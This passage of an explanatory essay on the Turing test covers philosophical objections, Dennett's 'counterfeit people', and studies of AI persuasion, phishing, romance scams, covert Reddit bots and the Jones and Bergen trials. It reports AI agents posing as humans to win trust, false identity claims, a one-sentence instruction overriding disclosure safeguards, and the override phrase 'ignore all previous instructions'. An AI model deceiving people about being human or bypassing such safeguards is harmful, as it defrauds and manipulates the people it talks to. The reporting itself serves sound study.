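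A common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, which would make him the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. McDermott thinks Searle makes the same mistake as people who dismiss the lookup table, because he compares one part of a computer with a person and then assumes that the computer's mental states must be that person's. The rule book would also have to be far more complicated than most readers imagine, so their first impression of the room may be unreliable. These objections don't show that the room understands Chinese, and philosophers still disagree.

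Searle's argument applies to every program, whether it is a lookup table or a detailed model of a brain. If he is right, no test of behaviour could establish understanding, so this limitation is not specific to Turing's test.

Searle's argument places no limit on what a machine can do. According to Aaronson, Searle concedes that a program might pass every conceivable empirical test for intelligence but denies that this would be enough. Aaronson adds that if Searle's best friend turned out to have a microchip in place of a brain, Searle would conclude that the friend had never been a person.

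The Chinese room argument doesn't settle how machines that pass the test would affect society. If the room can translate contracts accurately and cheaply, human translators will lose work whether or not anything in it understands Chinese. If it can design better chips, we can use them either way. Understanding may matter a great deal to whether a machine can be a friend or whether we could wrong it, but it doesn't affect whether a machine has human-level abilities or whether such machines would transform the economy.

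### Too easy to pass

The practical objections concern ability as well as understanding. In 1964 the philosopher Keith Gunderson parodied the test with a toe-stepping game, in which an interrogator puts his foot through a hole in a wall and tries to tell whether a man or a woman has stepped on it. A device that drops a box of rocks on the foot might do equally well, but that wouldn't show that rocks can imitate people. Success at one task, by whatever means, may show little about other abilities. The warning is fair, but conversation is a much broader task than stepping on toes, because an interrogator can ask about almost anything.

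A more serious worry is that people see minds where there are none. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) mentions a 1944 film of moving triangles and circles, which viewers can hardly help seeing as characters with motives. The tendency to treat a simple program as if it understood is called the Eliza effect, after ELIZA, a program that some users reacted to as if it were a real psychotherapist. In one session Rapaport describes, a user pretended to be Hamlet, and ELIZA repeated a remark from earlier in the conversation that happened to fit what the user had just said. This led the user to think about the play in a new way, though the insight was entirely the user's.

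The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford complained in 1995 that the result depends heavily on how perceptive the judge is. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, written before language models, makes a similar complaint about Turing's own sample questions. Most people can't write a sonnet on demand, so refusing to write one reveals nothing. The chess problem is a mate in one move, which anyone who plays chess can find, and the imaginary interrogator never follows up an interesting answer. The article quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who pointed out that when people can't tell a machine from a person, the machine may have become more human, but the person may equally have become "dumber and more computerlike".

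Contests lend some support to these complaints. In the Loebner Prize, an annual competition for chatbots, McDermott says that interviews usually lasted five minutes and that the organisers asked judges not to probe too sharply. Contestants invented zany characters, got the judges to talk about themselves, and used up the time with long prepared speeches. He considers the programs ridiculously easy to expose. He also argues that a chatbot ten times as long would not survive an interview ten times as long, because the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the length of the interview.

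Experimenters can deal with much of this by choosing sharper judges, giving them more time and rewarding them for being right. A three-party test also reduces the Eliza effect, because the interrogator has a real person to compare the machine with. He may imagine a mind behind the machine's answers, but he will usually find it easier to imagine one behind the person's. The protection is incomplete, since even ELIZA won 23% of its games in a three-party trial published in 2025. The objection is therefore strong against short, friendly tests but much weaker against long, adversarial ones.

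The New Atlantis raises another objection, which would apply even with better judges. It rejects the argument that we already judge other people by their answers. We accept any human being as a thinker on sight, it argues, and if someone talks nonsense we suppose that he is drunk or injured, not that he was never able to think. This is largely true, but it shows only that we seldom need conversation to decide whether a person thinks. We can't judge a machine by its species, so we need other evidence, and sensible answers to unexpected questions are an obvious source.

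### Too hard, or hard in the wrong way

The opposite complaint is that the test demands a likeness to humans that has nothing to do with intelligence. The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that interrogators could expose a machine by asking about associations people hardly know they have. For example, they might ask a group of people beforehand how suitable "Flugblogs" would be as a name for a breakfast cereal, then compare the machine's answer with theirs. French thought that only something that had experienced the world as humans do would reliably give human answers, so a highly intelligent machine without that experience would fail.

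He compared the Turing test to a test for flight on an island where seagulls are the only animals that fly. The islanders decide that a machine flies only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Aeroplanes and helicopters fail, although they obviously fly. An engineer who wanted to pass would have to work on flapping wings and gull-like turns, and might never build a useful aircraft. Hayes and Ford thought the Turing test had done this kind of harm to AI research, and McDermott agrees that its influence has been mostly negative.

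Passing the test is difficult partly because the machine must hide that it is a machine. If it presents itself as Aunt Bertha, it must say how tall she is, whether she is left-handed and when she last ate strawberries and cream. McDermott points out that its designers can either give it false beliefs about these things or have it lie. Either way, they are inventing a biography, which does not make the machine better at solving problems.

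French's prediction looks less secure now than it did in 1990. He assumed that a machine could acquire human associations only by living a human life, but people's writing contains many traces of those associations, and language models learn from a vast amount of it. A model might learn from text that "Flugblogs" is a bad name for a breakfast cereal. It would take an experiment to show whether the model could match people on a whole series of such questions.

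Turing accepted that the test might be too hard, in which case failing it would show little about intelligence. Passing such a hard test would be strong evidence if a machine had to be intelligent as well as convincingly human, but interrogators may be giving credit for the wrong things. If they choose a witness because it makes typing errors, uses slang and doesn't know the capital of Mongolia, a machine can gain votes by hiding its knowledge. A shallow machine that imitates people well could then pass the same test that an intelligent machine fails because it doesn't sound human. Researchers therefore need to know what the interrogators asked and why they decided as they did, as well as how often they were wrong.

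### Credulous and incredulous judges

Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, reconsidered these disputes in January 2026, when people were talking to language models every day. He thinks there are only various tests that resemble Turing's, so we should ask whether a system consistently passes many of them with many judges. He considers it a mistake to ask whether a machine has passed "the" Turing test.

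Rapaport distinguishes two kinds of judge. A credulous judge has a friendly conversation and either can't tell the system from a person or isn't interested in trying. An incredulous judge is an expert who probes aggressively for features that intelligence is supposed to require. He holds that language models have passed with credulous judges but generally not with incredulous ones. This explains how some people can say that machines passed years ago while others say that they haven't come close.

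His long list of missing features includes forming plans and intentions of one's own, acting without a prompt, revising beliefs, caring about truth and having a model of the world. He warns that models improve so fast that parts of the list may already be out of date. The claim that models only react and can't plan is hard to defend for the agents that now carry out long programming tasks.

The list also seems inconsistent with the rest of his essay. Rapaport says that a judge should respond only to a system's output, and that how the system produces it is irrelevant. Yet he objects that language models draw inferences without a separate reasoning module, and doubts that their questions come from real curiosity. A judge can't observe a reasoning module or real curiosity in a conversation, but can test whether a model's inferences are reliable. If they aren't, the missing module at most explains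 why. If they are, the objection is about how the model works, which Rapaport says is irrelevant.

A good explanation is evidence that a witness can reason about the subject, but poor evidence of how it reached its first answer. In Turing's example, the interrogator asks the witness to justify the phrase "a summer's day" in a sonnet. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow similarly asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation about Vera T. Sós, and it answered that Vera is a woman's name. That is a sensible reason, but it may not be why the model produced those pronouns. It could have generated a plausible justification afterwards, just as it would generate any other text. Patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated also sometimes invent reasons for actions whose real cause they don't know.

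Rapaport concludes that whether a model passes the Turing test is irrelevant to the social and moral problems of taking its output at face value. He once searched for the actor David Alan Grier, and Google's AI summary merged two men with the same name, describing Grier as an actor, a comedian and a professor of science and technology policy. The mistake would have been just as bad if a person had made it, and readers ought to check important claims in either case. But Rapaport also says that fluent language leads people to trust models' output. If he is right, the ability to sound human is relevant to those problems, because it affects how many people check.

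## The view that passing matters because machines can stand in for people

Some people believe that passing the Turing test matters because a machine that nobody can tell from a person can take a person's place in a conversation, whether or not it thinks. Friendship, campaigning, business and fraud all depend on what people believe about who is writing to them, and machines that pass make those beliefs unreliable. If this view is right, passing could cause transformative change as well as signal it.

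### Counterfeit people

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Atlantic* in 2023. He called machines that pass for people online "counterfeit people" and "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*).

Dennett compared machines that pass as people to counterfeit money. A forged banknote cheats the shopkeeper who accepts it, but it also harms people who never touch it. Once forgeries are common, shopkeepers have to check every note and may refuse some genuine ones. Dennett thought counterfeit people would do enormous damage to trust even if everyone learned reliable ways of exposing them. He therefore wanted the law to ban making counterfeit people and passing them along.

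Dennett also feared for democracy, which depends on the informed consent of voters. He expected powerful people, companies and governments to use counterfeit people to play on voters' fears until voters either accepted policies that made them even easier to manipulate or stopped paying attention. This part of the argument is less secure, because politicians and advertisers already do such things with human staff. Counterfeit people would have to be much cheaper or more effective to make a large difference. Dennett did point out that counterfeit people, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce. Running another copy of a program may well cost less than hiring another campaigner.

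Some readers of Daily Nous asked whether Dennett could consistently call these machines counterfeit. In his philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs and desires to the extent that treating it as if it had them helps us predict what it will do, so a chatbot that we can usefully treat this way would seem to have real ones. Another reader replied that Dennett never claimed that everything with beliefs is a person, which answers the objection. The argument about trust also doesn't depend on his philosophy of mind. A forged note is a forgery because of where it came from, even if it is easy to spend, and a machine with real beliefs would still deceive someone who thought she was writing to a human being.

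### A test of substitution and deception

Jones and Bergen, the cognitive scientists who have run several of the recent trials, similarly treat the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a machine can take a person's place without the other party noticing. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine is. Jones calls it "a game about lying for the models" and says they seem to be very good at it. Bergen adds that many people would like to use bots to obtain social security numbers, win votes or sell products.

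A machine can replace a person without passing for one. A cash machine does part of a bank clerk's job, though nobody mistakes it for a clerk. Passing matters only when people would behave differently if they knew they were dealing with a machine. To find out how much it matters, we would need to compare how people respond to a machine when they know what it is and when they don't. Few studies make this comparison, so we often have to infer from other evidence whether an effect depended on people not knowing.

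The test is also an imperfect guide to deception in ordinary life. People who suspect nothing are easier to fool than interrogators. But someone about to send money to a stranger has more reason to be careful than an interrogator, and can insist on a phone call or a meeting.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence on whether machines can replace human persuaders. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI.

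In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a language model or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. They also moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers.

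In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more and people who talked to the model gave about 21p more.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

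The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so the main results can't show directly whether concealment mattered. But anyone watching for a machine would have noticed, because the models averaged 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

The researchers then made the models write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Participants rated these models as more humanlike, by 7.5 points out of 100, but the models were less persuasive and only tied with debaters who had spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them. This was probably because the unrestricted models fit in about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed ones. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

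The models therefore probably didn't need to pass as human to be more persuasive than people. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But even the slowed models were as persuasive as coached champions, so a campaign that wanted to hide its use of machines could make them type like people without losing that level of persuasiveness.

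### Fraud

Language models can also replace people who write fraudulent messages. In phishing, a fraudster sends an email that tricks the recipient into clicking on a link, often by pretending to be someone the recipient trusts. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports that 12% of recipients clicked on links in ordinary scam emails, compared with 54% for personalised emails, whether written by human experts or by an AI system without human help. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study of 9,000 people at a large university in which emails by language models worked as well as those by communications professionals.

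A phisher has to conceal who sent the message and why. People often click on automated emails from their bank, so a phishing email doesn't have to seem written by a person. A single email also doesn't test whether a machine can keep up a conversation. These studies show that a machine can do the work of a skilled fraudster, which is worrying, but they show little about the effects of passing the Turing test.

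Romance scams depend much more directly on passing. The fraudster befriends or courts the victim over weeks of messages, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, imitated the trust-building stage with 22 volunteers. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages for a week with two partners and believed both were people, but one was an AI agent. The agent's software split long replies into short messages, added small typing errors, delayed its answers and sometimes restarted the conversation after a silence. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partner persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also reported trusting the agent more.

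The experiment was small, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The human partners had only six hours of training, so experienced criminals might have done better. The two partners also recommended different apps. None of the volunteers knew they were talking to a machine, so the experiment doesn't show how much their trust depended on not knowing. One volunteer described the agent as "a very good listener", and people can enjoy that in software too. But the actual scam almost certainly needs concealment, because the victim follows the investment advice of someone she believes has grown rich by following it himself.

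Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. At one operation in Myanmar, 87% of the staff of about 300 handled the opening and trust-building conversations. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None of them knew of an operation that had fully automated the trust-building, and they said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models. So cost may delay the replacement of people even where machines can imitate them well enough. If the models become cheaper, this kind of fraud could grow a great deal, although people already commit it by pretending to be someone else.

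### Bots in online communities

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. The software guessed users' age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts to tailor its arguments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments. The accounts claimed an identity, such as a profession or membership of a social group, in 43% of them and appealed to personal experience in 65%. These percentages are approximate because Jaidka and Ahmed used another language model to classify the comments and checked samples of its work.

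This intervention needed concealment. The forum prohibited undisclosed bots, and an argument that begins with the writer's experience as a trauma counsellor has no credibility if the reader knows the writer is a program. The released comments don't show how persuasive the accounts were compared with people, but the reaction fits Dennett's argument about trust. Reddit banned the accounts, its chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong, and some users asked how the researchers knew the people they were trying to persuade weren't bots too.

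Other experiments suggest that bots have smaller effects, or useful ones that don't depend on hiding that they are bots. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards from accounts that appeared to belong either to people or to bots. The awards were presented as recognition of the users' logic, sensitivity or integrity, or as lottery prizes. They did not make users more active, and lottery awards from bots could make them less active, though awards did encourage users to talk to one another directly. However, an award is a very simple kind of influence, and a bot that can hold a conversation might have more effect.

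*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes one of the few experiments that varied whether people knew they were talking to an AI. Groups of four or five people spent ten minutes discussing whether to use AI in healthcare, and a bot called Alex joined some of the groups to raise arguments they had missed. The experimenters presented Alex as an ordinary participant or moderator in some groups, and as an AI participant or AI moderator in others. Alex broadened the discussion even when it was labeled as an AI.

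### Companions that people know are machines

Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI's, are programs that people talk to as friends, partners or fictional characters. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, 72% of American teenagers said they had used an AI companion at least once. Most users know these companions are software, as did the people who confided in ELIZA in the 1960s.

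An AI companion can take up time and affection that might have gone to another person, even when its user knows it is a machine. It is always available, rarely loses patience and doesn't need comforting in return. These advantages don't depend on its passing as human, and some might disappear if it did, since users may tell a machine things they would be ashamed to tell a person.

The abilities that help a machine pass the test still matter in a companion. One that couldn't follow a conversation or remember what its user cared about would not keep many users for long. If companions do change how people live, success in the Turing test might have been an early sign, but the change would come from machines being good company rather than from people mistaking them for humans.

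### Duties to disclose

Several governments now require companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect, but systems already on the market by 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply with this marking rule. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

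California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. If a reasonable person might think that a companion is human, the operator must clearly say that it isn't. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the companion is a machine and that they should take a break. The law also requires operators to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts.

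China's rules on human-like AI services came into force in July 2026. The regulator's December 2025 draft required services to tell users they were talking to AI, remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and intervene if they showed signs of dependence.

The reminders to take a break exist because disclosure doesn't solve every problem. Someone who spends six hours a day with a companion already knows it's a machine, so telling her again may not help. If the harm comes from what makes the companion appealing, regulators have to address how the service works and how people use it.

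### Whether disclosure and identity checks are enough

The philosopher Eric Schliesser, in *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), called Dennett's essay alarmist. Even if Dennett is right about trust, the harm may be manageable, because people can adapt. They can require honest companies to label their machines and ask strangers to prove who they are before trusting them with anything important. A persuasive machine is also much less dangerous if it can't get an account. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that authentication already limits who can reach people on many platforms, and they expect such checks to increase as AI becomes more powerful.

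Requiring labels works best with companies that have a reputation to protect and can be fined, and badly with criminals, who are already breaking the law. The models in the romance-scam experiment had safeguards that should have made them disclose that they were AI, but Gressel and colleagues found that a single sentence of instructions overrode those safeguards. The filters they tested flagged none of the scam conversations, probably because each message looked friendly and harmless. Some capable models are also free to download, including Llama 3.1 405B, which Jones and Bergen tested. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer can leave the label out.

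Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure rules would be insufficient even if everyone obeyed them, because a label doesn't show whether an argument is manipulative or its sources are sound. This is true, but a label would have undermined much of what the Reddit accounts did, such as claiming to be a survivor of abuse, because readers would have known that the accounts were run by a program.

Dennett thought technology could help, and proposed a watermark for machine-made content, modelled on the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on banknotes. Phones and computers would detect the watermark and warn their users, and anyone who removed it would face "horrific penalties". But this watermark would mark fakes, so a forger would only have to remove it, rather than reproduce it as he must with the pattern on genuine banknotes. Removing it from text is fairly easy because another program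 can reword the text.

A certificate showing that an account belongs to a real person would be the closer equivalent of a genuine banknote. Certificates would make it harder for one fraudster to run a thousand false accounts, though they wouldn't stop a certified person from pasting in a machine's replies. They could also expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone asking for advice about a violent husband. The protection is probably worth the inconvenience for bank transfers, and many banks already require proof of identity, but an anonymous forum would lose some of its usefulness.

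## Whether machines have passed the test

Language models have passed the short version of the Turing test, in which ordinary people question a human and a machine side by side for a few minutes. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) found that interrogators chose one model over the real human in 73% of games. No machine has yet faced hours of questioning by experts with an incentive to expose it, and people who consider that the real test still say machines haven't passed.

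### Contests before language models

Port recounts in *Tehisaru tajub kaasroboti inimlikkust päris inimesest ehedamana* that Hugh Loebner offered a cash prize in 1990 for a program that could convince judges they were talking to a person. The chatbots that entered the Loebner contests did not impress McDermott.

The first widely reported "pass" came in 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges at a contest that it was human, exceeding the organisers' threshold. It claimed to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and wrote in English. In the Arabic news site Elaph's article *معركة خاسرة" للبشرية.. كيف أصبح التمييز بين الإنسان والروبوت شبه مستحيل؟* (2026), the philosopher Markus Pantsar objects that this was unfair, because the program's failings resembled those people would expect in a Ukrainian teenager's English. A judge could blame a clumsy or ignorant answer on the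 boy's age or his grasp of the language.

The threshold, taken from Turing's forecast, was also too low, because a program could meet it even if two thirds of its judges were not fooled. Proudfoot lists several other systems that admirers said had passed, including IBM's quiz program Watson and Google Duplex, which makes telephone bookings. She concluded in 2024 that none of the reported tests had followed Turing's specifications.

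*Human or Not?*, the online game with two-minute chats, used language models. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games but in only 60% of games against a bot. The bots therefore passed for human 40% of the time, well above Turing's 30%. But for the overall rate to be 68%, players must have correctly identified real people in more than 68% of games with them, so the bots still passed for human much less often than people did.

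### Two results for GPT-4

Jones and Bergen worked on two studies that gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a two-party Turing test, and the results are easy to confuse. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, compared with 66% for real people. GPT-4 therefore failed by the standard of doing as well as a person.

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, and a later model, GPT-4o, reached 77%. GPT-4 had gained only about four points since the first study, a smaller improvement than the title suggests, and real people still did better than GPT-4, at 67%. The main change was the pass mark, which GPT-4 met in the second study because interrogators' verdicts on it were no better than a coin flip.

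A machine can do fairly well in a two-party test and still lose most three-party games, because messages that seem human on their own may look slightly less convincing beside a real person's. Jones and Bergen cite two earlier three-party trials, one of which Proudfoot helped run, in which interrogators correctly identified older language models as machines more than 90% of the time.

### The three-party trials

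Jones and Bergen released their first three-party results in March 2025, and the journal *PNAS* published them in May 2026 with a longer replication. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness.

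The interrogator saw both conversations on a split screen and sent the first message in each. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and the software delayed the machine's replies in proportion to the length of the messages. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose the witness he thought was human, rated his confidence and gave a reason. The analysis covers 1,023 of these games.

The two main models were GPT-4.5 from OpenAI and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta. Each played with either of two prompts. The plain prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the rules, recent news and things the players would know, such as their pay or which psychology courses were running. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, and GPT-4o with the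 plain prompt, served as comparisons.

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games and LLaMa won 56%. With the plain prompt, they won 36% and 38%. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, won 21% without a persona, which was no better than the 23% won by ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

In the replication, 205 new players from Prolific completed 396 games and had to continue each one for a full fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, using the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

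### Who passes by which mark

Whether these win rates count as passing depends on the pass mark, so the table shows how each result compares with three different ones. "Significantly" means that a difference that large would rarely occur if interrogators were only guessing.

| Machine | Players | Games | Win rate | At least 30% | Not significantly below 50% | Significantly above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
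| GPT-4.5, persona | Students | 107 | 69% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.5, persona | Prolific | 147 | 76% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LLaMa, persona | Students | 108 | 45% | Yes | Yes | No |
| LLaMa, persona | Prolific | 139 | 65% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.5, plain | Students | 65 | 28% | No | No | No |
| GPT-4.5, plain | Prolific | 76 | 42% | Yes | Yes | No |
| LLaMa, plain | Students | 53 | 26% | No | No | No |
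| LLaMa, plain | Prolific | 70 | 47% | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o, plain | Students | 54 | 17% | No | No | No |
| GPT-4o, plain | Prolific | 71 | 25% | No | No | No |
| ELIZA | Students | 60 | 18% | No | No | No |
| ELIZA | Prolific | 73 | 27% | No | No | No |
| GPT-5, persona, 15 minutes | Prolific | 150 | 59% | Yes | Yes | Borderline |
| LLaMa, persona, 15 minutes | Prolific | 151 | 56% | Yes | Yes | No |
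| ELIZA, 15 minutes | Prolific | 95 | 17% | No | No | No |

Turing's 30% threshold is too low to be very useful. ELIZA passed as human in 20 of its 73 games with players recruited through Prolific, and two more such games would have put it above 30%.

The second mark, which Jones and Bergen use, is better, but a machine can pass it because the experiment was small. GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt won only 42% of its Prolific games, yet it counts as passing because 76 games are too few to rule out bad luck. The same share of 304 games would have been clearly below 50%. GPT-4.5 with this prompt failed outright among the students. Saying that it passes without a persona would therefore be misleading, and Jones and Bergen don't say so.

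Beating 50% is harder, and careless interrogators can't produce that result, because someone guessing at random will choose the machine half the time, not 73%. GPT-4.5 with its persona beat 50% in both groups, so its result is by far the strongest in the table. LLaMa's 45% among the students is a much weaker result.

A win rate of 73% is too high for a perfect imitation, which would win about half the time. If the interrogators had known they were misreading the difference, they could have chosen whichever witness seemed less human and been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ too. If two real people competed as witnesses, one might regularly beat the other because of her personality or writing style, and nobody would conclude that the winner wasn't human.

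This reply works on the question of passing, but the result means that GPT-4.5 matched the interrogators' idea of a person more closely than it matched the other players. The Prolific players averaged 39 years old and the persona was about 19, but the model did better against the Prolific players than against students of its supposed age.

### How much the persona prompt matters

Eugene Goostman's critics complained about its persona, and one could make a similar complaint about Jones and Bergen's, an introverted teenager who types in slang. Short, offhand replies suit the character and reveal little. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models and finding which combinations worked best, so the people who wrote and selected the prompt deserve some of the credit for the result.

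Jones and Bergen argue that the models still passed. Every program needs instructions, and without them a language model would say that it is an AI. A developer could also train the behaviour into the model, and nobody would think the result very different. They add that simple tricks can't fully explain a pass in a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same test. Goostman's excuses made its mistakes forgivable, but a judge would usually still find a real person's answers more human.

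This defence works for the claim that a machine can pass, since that takes only one successful combination of model and prompt. It works less well for claims about the model's intelligence, because the plain prompt told the models exactly what the goal was and they still wrote like assistants. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take" to do so. The human witnesses weren't coached either, and Jones and Bergen wonder whether they would have caught up if someone had told them to play a teenager who uses slang.

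### What interrogators asked

Interrogators mostly didn't ask the kind of question Turing had in mind. In 61% of the five-minute games they made small talk about the witness's day or job, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked outright whether the witness was human, and they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

The interrogators gave similar reasons. The most common kind, at 27%, was about how the witness wrote, for example that "they had a typo". Another 23% were about how the conversation went, such as whether the witness dodged questions. Many interrogators said they could just tell.

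Interrogators were most often right when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a phrase meant to override the model's prompt, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few of them did either, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. The models had learned from the large amount people have written about experiences such as being in love.

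Interrogators' verdicts were most reliable when they were based on how directly a witness handled questions or on what the witness didn't know. One interrogator correctly chose a witness as the human because they "didn't know something that any AI should know". To pass, a language model therefore has to leave much of its knowledge out of its answers. This makes a win hard to interpret as evidence of intelligence, since interrogators seldom tested reasoning, and when they did, a poor answer could make the witness seem human.

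ELIZA's victories show how much interrogators relied on their expectations of AI. Some people judged it to be the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of a modern chatbot. They didn't think it was clever. The same program could win more or fewer games as people's expectations of chatbots change.

The students were better interrogators than the Prolific players, particularly against LLaMa, which beat the students in 45% of games and the Prolific players in 65%. Students could ask each other about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. They also asked more logic and maths questions. But they did better than the Prolific players with nearly every kind of question, so their choice of questions can't fully explain the difference. Knowing about language models or often using chatbots didn't make people reliably more accurate in either group.

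### What more time changed

In a five-minute game, the interrogator has to divide the time between two witnesses, so each conversation is short. The typical conversation had eight messages, so each witness answered about four questions, no more than in *Human or Not?*. In the fifteen-minute games, each witness answered about eleven.

Jones and Bergen conclude that their original result wasn't due to lack of time, and they are right in the sense that the models still passed with more time. But the extra time may have helped the interrogators somewhat. GPT-5's 59% win rate in the fifteen-minute games is well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 achieved in five-minute games against Prolific players, though the models themselves also differ. LLaMa gives a fairer comparison because it had the same persona prompt and the same kind of players both times. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's fell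 from 27% to 17%. Each drop is small enough to be chance, but both favor the interrogators, and in the five-minute games LLaMa's interrogators were also more accurate when the game went on longer. Within the fifteen-minute games, however, people who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

### A test in Finnish

The trials in California and on Prolific were in English, which has much more training text than most languages. *Cultural Competence in Context*, by Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen, describes a three-party trial in Finnish from May 2026. The researchers predicted that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail. Finnish text is relatively scarce, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written standard. In earlier games between humans, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country had struggled to pass as majority Finns.

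The model passed in a trial of 36 games, where the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times, and too uncertain to count three times. This gives a score of 0.03, where zero is chance. With so few games, the true score could be as high as about 0.36, equivalent to roughly 23 right verdicts and 10 wrong ones. The trial is good evidence that Finns can't easily spot the model, but it doesn't show that they do no better than guessing.

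The model wrote the persona itself, after the researchers described the experiment and asked it to suggest a prompt for playing the human. The prompt describes a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who writes quickly on a phone, forgets details, is sometimes evasive and avoids lists and "continual friendly validation". This partly answers Bergen's doubt, because the model worked out what it would take to seem human once someone asked it. The researchers added one instruction, that each answer should be about as long as the human's. This removed a clue judges might have used, but the researchers can't say how much it helped the model.

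Judges did worst when they relied on language. Sixteen judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, in 23 verdicts altogether, of which two were right and 15 were wrong. In one game, the judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One said to start exercising earlier and to buy Bitcoin at 18. The other said not to worry so much about what people think, left out a comma and used a colloquial verb form. The judge picked the second as the human because of the missing comma and the verb form.

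Judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal history and tastes, and when they probed for known weaknesses of language models. Judging by language was sensible, since it has been the most reliable clue in human-only games of this kind, but it failed because the judges had an outdated idea of what a model can write. Segersven also reports that in an earlier test among rock climbers, a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

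Games in the Finnish trial lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, much longer than those in the American trials. But each judge was also answering someone else's questions, and on average asked only about five of his own. He saw both answers together, so he couldn't use their speed as a clue. We therefore can't tell from this trial how a model would do under an hour of sustained questioning.

### Imitating one particular person

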